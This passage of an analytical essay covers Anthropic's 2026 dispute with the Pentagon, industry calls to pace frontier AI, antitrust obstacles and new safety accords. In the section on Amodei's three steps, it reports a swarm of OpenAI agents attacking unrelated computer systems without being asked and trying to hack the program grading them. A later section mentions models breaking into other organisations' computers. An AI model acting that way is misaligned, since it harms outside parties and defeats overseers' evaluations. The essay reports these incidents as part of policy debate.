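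But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. If unpredictability alone justified excluding a supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude every supplier of advanced AI. Katsas raised the models' opacity at the hearing in May. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

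The judges also gave different accounts of an incident during an overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit describes a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin writes that an unnamed Anthropic executive said something to a software supplier, and that Amodei confirmed before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

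Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, one designation is void and the other stands. The government has not treated Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using the company's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

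### What rival companies agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems that month. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI's contract contained the same two principles, no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. A few days later, after criticism, the company added a clause against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but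 a limit defined by current policy can indeed disappear when the policy changes. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's clause for that reason.

The Information reported in April that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly said that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Eight years earlier, employees had forced Google out of a $9 million contract for labelling video.

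Some employees of Google and OpenAI still objected and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. So did Catholic moral theologians, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of investors who choose companies by their values. The opinion lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government.

### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The phase-out period let the military keep using Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

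Fox News reports that the military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and says humans made the final decisions. Press reports citing American officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

It is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in choosing the school. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. This is plausible, since Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude. For the same reason, the company could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting the two exclusions.

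The number of targets is limited evidence of how much control humans had. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one officer to check, but if fifty officers were always on duty, each could spend 72 minutes on a target. Nobody outside the military knows which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic's exclusion would not have applied in either case, because it covers weapons that attack without a human decision and doesn't specify how carefully a human must check each target.

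### What each company stood to gain

Google's 2018 pledge is easy to explain commercially. It calmed the staff and impressed the public, and Google lost only one small contract. When military work became valuable and the staff became easier to replace, Google changed its policy. Its executives may have been sincere both times, but the record can be explained without assuming that they were.

Anthropic's refusal also has a commercial explanation. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to a company with revenue in the billions. Giving in would have damaged its reputation for safety, and researchers who had joined because of that reputation might have left. Anthropic also gained good publicity, with Claude rising to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within about a day of the blacklisting.

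This explanation is convincing until 24 February but less so afterwards. By then, Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with it and every other agency. The company refused two days later, when it was likely to lose far more than one contract. That risk makes the refusal the most credible moral stand any AI company has taken in these cases. Amodei may have expected the courts to help him, and one did, but he couldn't have been sure.

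### Conscience and democratic authority

People have a strong moral claim to refuse to take part in what they think is wrong, and a company is a way for people to work together. A company's engineers also know how its product fails. Anthropic's view that Claude could not safely run a weapon alone was partly a technical warning, and a government that can overrule such warnings by threatening its suppliers will hear fewer of them. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in May, saying that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't suit them, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

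On the other side, if executives such as Dario Amodei decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, they are making defence policy without having won an election, and voters can't remove them as they can a president. Joel Thayer, who filed the only brief for the government, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An army that has built its plans around Claude can't easily replace it in the middle of a war.

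The effect of one company's refusal to supply a government depends on how many other suppliers there are. More than twenty drug companies had already refused to supply American prisons with drugs for executions when Pfizer joined them in 2016, and states that had lawfully adopted lethal injection struggled to carry it out. One refusal would have made no difference, but together the companies obstructed a policy that legislatures had chosen. Opponents of the death penalty have every reason to admire them for it, but companies whose morals those opponents dislike would have the same power.

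Anthropic was in a weaker position than the drug companies. Its competitors were willing to sell, it could not switch Claude off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its refusal looks much more like declining business than a veto. The democratic argument is also weaker than Hegseth made it sound, because Congress had never voted for "all lawful uses", a rule he had introduced himself in a memorandum seven weeks before he enforced it.

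The argument from democracy justifies the Pentagon in buying from another company, and perhaps in stopping its contractors from building Claude into weapons systems it has to rely on. It doesn't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from customers who have nothing to do with the military.

### Would legislation settle it?

Congress could settle part of the dispute by banning the two uses. "All lawful uses" would then exclude them, and Anthropic could sign the Pentagon's clause without giving up either limit. Elected legislators would make the decision, as Hegseth's argument requires, and the ban would also bind OpenAI, Google and xAI. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly bind governments, if they could agree on one.

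Congress has come close to restricting surveillance. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying Americans' data when they would otherwise need a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to write, because legislators would have to say how much a human must know about a target before approving it. The strikes on Iran suggest that how much the human knows matters more than whether a human is involved at all.

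A statute would not settle the whole dispute. Much of the military use would be classified, so a breach might never be discovered. Congress might also vote to allow the uses that Anthropic rejects. The company would then be in the same position as in February, but with both Congress and the president against it.

Britain's 1990 law on embryo research offers a precedent by exempting people with a conscientious objection from any duty to take part in the work it covers. Congress could protect suppliers in a similar way by limiting the 2018 law to adversaries, as the older statute does, or by stating that openly refusing a contract term is not a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy AI from a company with fewer ethical objections.

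## The 2026 calls from inside AI companies for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to help slow the development of new AI models, whereas the company's dispute with the Pentagon was about models it had already built. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX, also said that development should slow. These calls were industry-driven, since any resulting rule would bind the callers' own companies, but industries rarely ask for limits on their main business.

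### The employees' statement

Employees had raised the subject first. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a joint statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows 267 anonymous signers. The named signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Close to 1,400 people had signed by 22 September, according to *Experts* (Christian, 2026).

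*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to "support an international effort" to produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" once AI development is automated. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing the frontier as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. The signers therefore wanted governments to have the means to slow development later, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Those means would include a way to check that a rival had really slowed.

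They noted that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with each model helping to build the next. Amodei wrote in September that this had begun at Anthropic and across the industry, and that it had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that a time might come when "the world will need to pace" AI development. Other people suspected the signers of advertising their products or seeking regulatory capture. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signer he knows is sincere. Although he objects to the critics' guesses about motives, he makes a similar guess himself, suggesting that they may be partly afraid of finding out how serious things are.

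### A resignation and nine hours of agreement

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

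*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September.

David Sacks, who still advised President Trump on technology, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The evidence suggests otherwise, because Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). The company was about to go public, so a staged resignation would have been expensive for him.

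Coxon probably influenced the timing of the executives' calls more than their content. Amodei had signed the employees' statement six weeks earlier, and he is unlikely to have written a long essay with a three-step plan in four days.

Musk's support deserves the least weight because he incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in support of a six-month pause.

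### Amodei's three steps

Amodei does not want to stop training models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
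2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The speed of progress convinced Amodei, and so did an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

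He did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He says studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but it overlooks the time needed to make laws. Britain took eight years from appointing Mary Warnock's committee to passing a law on embryo research. Legislators could have started work on AI in 2023 without a more capable model to study.

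### The antitrust waiver

Amodei's second step raises a problem under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two carmakers that agreed to delay a better engine would be breaking the law, and a court might rule the same way on two AI companies that agreed to delay a better model. Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver from the US government so that companies could coordinate on safety. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*) and said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

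A good motive is no defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that the argument belonged in Congress. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, private customers still could.

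Sacks thought the request was a pretext. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei had named as an example.

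Some of the criticism that these calls serve the companies' own interests is fair. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is close to what a cartel offers its members. He had also called for the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, a power much like the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could pass it.

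Amodei replied to such charges in August that everything depends on "what the 'regulation' consists of". He said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). His principle is right, and it also applies to his own proposals. Requiring tests for only the largest models spares small companies, but a power to block releases is riskier because whoever controls it could use it against a competitor.

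Sacks told the companies that the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it", but the Sherman Act may forbid competitors from making such an agreement. Each company could legally slow down by itself, but it would have no assurance that the others would follow.

Product liability is also a weak substitute for approval when the possible harm is very large. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could kill the people who would sue. Liability works better for ordinary accidents. The European Union will rely on it more from 9 December 2026, when it begins to treat stand-alone software as a product and hold its maker strictly liable for defects.

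### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down, which would give subscribers less for their money. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they based the complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

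The customers' case is hard to prove. Similar statements by several executives on the same day are not in themselves an agreement, and an executive who says he needs permission to make a deal has probably not made one yet. Altman's remark may mean that OpenAI would act alone. The customers would also have to show that they received worse products than they otherwise would have.

Even a weak lawsuit counts against Sacks's claim that the companies needed no protection, though. Customers sued them within a week of his saying so, and the companies' lawyers will now be wary of any meeting about the pace of AI development, whether or not the customers win.

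Congress could exempt companies from antitrust law, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. They preferred guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

### Why a firm might not slow down alone

When asked why they don't just slow down, the companies answer that a firm that does so alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals. The table illustrates this problem with invented annual profits for two firms. If both race, they spend heavily on computing power just to stay level, money they would save if both slowed down.

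| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | A earns $8 billion, B earns $8 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $12 billion |
| Firm A races | A earns $12 billion, B earns $2 billion | A earns $5 billion, B earns $5 billion |

If B slows, A earns $12 billion by racing and $8 billion by slowing. If B races, A earns $5 billion by racing and $2 billion by slowing. A earns more by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn $5 billion each, though each would earn $8 billion if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

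The firms face this choice every year, not just once as in the table, so a firm that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to stop cooperating. Suppose A cheats, B notices after a year, and both then race permanently. A gains $4 billion in the first year and loses $3 billion in every later one. Cheating doesn't pay if A values each year's profit at 57% or more of the previous year's. If B takes two years to notice, the figure rises to about 76%, so the agreement is harder to keep. This is a good reason to start with embedded evaluators, who could detect cheating early. But if a one-year lead lets a firm's AI improve itself so far that no rival can catch up, later punishment may be impossible.

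The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. Two companies that agreed to keep prices high would face the same payoffs, with "slow" meaning "charge more", so readers can't use the table to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. The difference depends on the effects on customers, who lose if better products arrive late, and on the public, which gains if fewer models go wrong. The table doesn't allow for degrees of slowing, or for managers who would accept a lower profit to avoid a disaster.

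Tobacco companies were in a similar position in 1969. Each advertised on television largely because the others did, and they offered to stop together if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971, and the industry's advertising costs fell by about 30% that year. The ban suited the companies, and many people who cared about public health had wanted it too.

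A law has the same advantage for AI, because firms can obey it without making an agreement with each other. With the payoffs in the table, any fine above $4 billion that was certain to be imposed would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did, but California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

By 30 November, Amodei was proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and provide for pacing frontier AI development in general.

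### Trump and the race with China

A law of this kind would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. President Trump gave the idea little support. Speaking about AI at the United Nations on 22 September, he said he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in", and ten days later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused the international part. His government did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow AI development.

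China was also hostile, calling the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Its reaction is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. Beijing probably sees this as a request to stay behind the United States in AI.

Some researchers think the United States could slow down by itself without losing its advantage over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having nine times as much AI computing power as China, which a slower pace would not remove. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models, by training on their output or stealing them, so slower American progress would slow China too.

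How long a slowdown is needed matters more than either point. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China, as he writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If he is right about the time needed, a purely American law would not be enough, and Trump's refusal to work with China is a more serious obstacle than his dislike of regulation.

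### How two Catholic advisers judged the calls

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, and concluded that others should treat their judgement with great respect.

Insiders have knowledge, but they also have shares in their companies. Green's argument is strongest for Coxon, who had the knowledge and gave up the shares, and for the hundreds of ordinary employees who would lose money if their companies grew more slowly. It is weaker for chief executives, whose alarming forecasts can also serve as advertising. Green is also close to the industry, having advised Anthropic and supported it in court.

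Cardinal Michael Czerny, who coordinates the Vatican's AI commission, was impressed by the warnings and drew a firmer conclusion, telling a German newspaper that stricter rules were indispensable, according to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He said he could hardly think of another case in which the people most deeply involved were among the first to raise the alarm, except perhaps some nuclear physicists. He compared AI to a world that suddenly had cars but no traffic rules, whereas real cars developed slowly and the rules developed with them.

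Biologists provide a better precedent than the physicists. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments in genetic engineering, and said they would do so themselves. Researchers observed the moratorium until a conference in California the following February worked out safety rules, which the US government turned into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Berg's group stopped first and asked for rules afterwards. But there was hardly a biotechnology industry at the time, so stopping delayed the scientists' work by some months and cost them very little money.

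Czerny was not optimistic that regulation would succeed because governments had handled climate change and arms control so badly. Three weeks later, Pope Leo made the missing institutions his most urgent point.

### What the companies gave up

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In February 2026, the month it defied the Pentagon, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. This reasoning matches the payoff table and is consistent with the call for coordination seven months later. But Anthropic withdrew its promise shortly before its chief executive decided that the industry was moving too fast, which is when the promise would have been most useful.

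Anthropic has made small concessions since September. It gave six METR staff employee-like access and cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions, according to its 15 October announcement. OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings pose a real risk to a company, but they do not by themselves delay a model.

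The only delay with a specified length is 14 days. For that long after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he was almost speechless at how short this is. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from an extreme level of capability, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days at most. Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, so it may grow.

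Both companies also had to decide whether to go public. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it gave up rather little by waiting. Anthropic went ahead in November, with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is poor evidence of alarm, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Public shareholders can't choose Anthropic's directors, but a falling share price would make a long delay harder to bear, since many employees hold stock.

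This suggests that the executives wanted a slowdown mainly if their rivals slowed down too, though it doesn't show that they were lying. Coxon, the only person who certainly lost something because of his opinion, had no company to protect.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitments to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

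The signers had different motives. Some were safety researchers who thought Anthropic was moving too fast. Others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop as quickly as possible and have long resented Anthropic's warnings. This is a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition that opposes a company rather than supporting a rule, and it would split if anyone asked the signers what Anthropic should do next. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Musk's xAI, an Anthropic competitor, on safety for a token salary.

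The charge is largely accurate, because Anthropic warns about self-improving AI and builds models that speed up its own research. Whether this makes the company unsafe depends on what it is compared with. Its competitors are in the same race, and several have made fewer commitments. Someone choosing between AI companies could reasonably prefer Anthropic, but signing is also reasonable if the question is whether any company should do this work.

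In his essay of 30 November, Amodei gives Anthropic's side, arguing that a company that builds AI carefully can start a "race to the top", because employees and customers reward good practices and competitors then copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

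The best evidence for a race to the top is that the commitment to embedded evaluators spread. Altman matched it on the day the laboratories came out for a slower pace, and 17 days later six companies promised to have independent evaluators. Their promise was weaker, since it did not require employee-like access. The argument also does not apply to the commitment that mattered most to Anthropic's critics, its promise to pause, because other companies cannot copy a promise that Anthropic has withdrawn.

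### What governments have done since

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
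2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. According to its terms, legislation may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

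On the day of the signing, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The report showed a weakness in the arrangement, since a company can have the first two layers and still ignore the findings. The outside evaluator and the board committee might make that harder, but the accord names no penalty for a company that leaves them out. Congress has considered firmer rules, including the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

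On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call therefore can't solve the problem in the payoff table, because a signatory that slowed down would still have rivals free to race.

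Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, the rule that let Russia weaken the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November.

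Burnham also indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked in September for such a law, which Britain could pass without other countries' consent.
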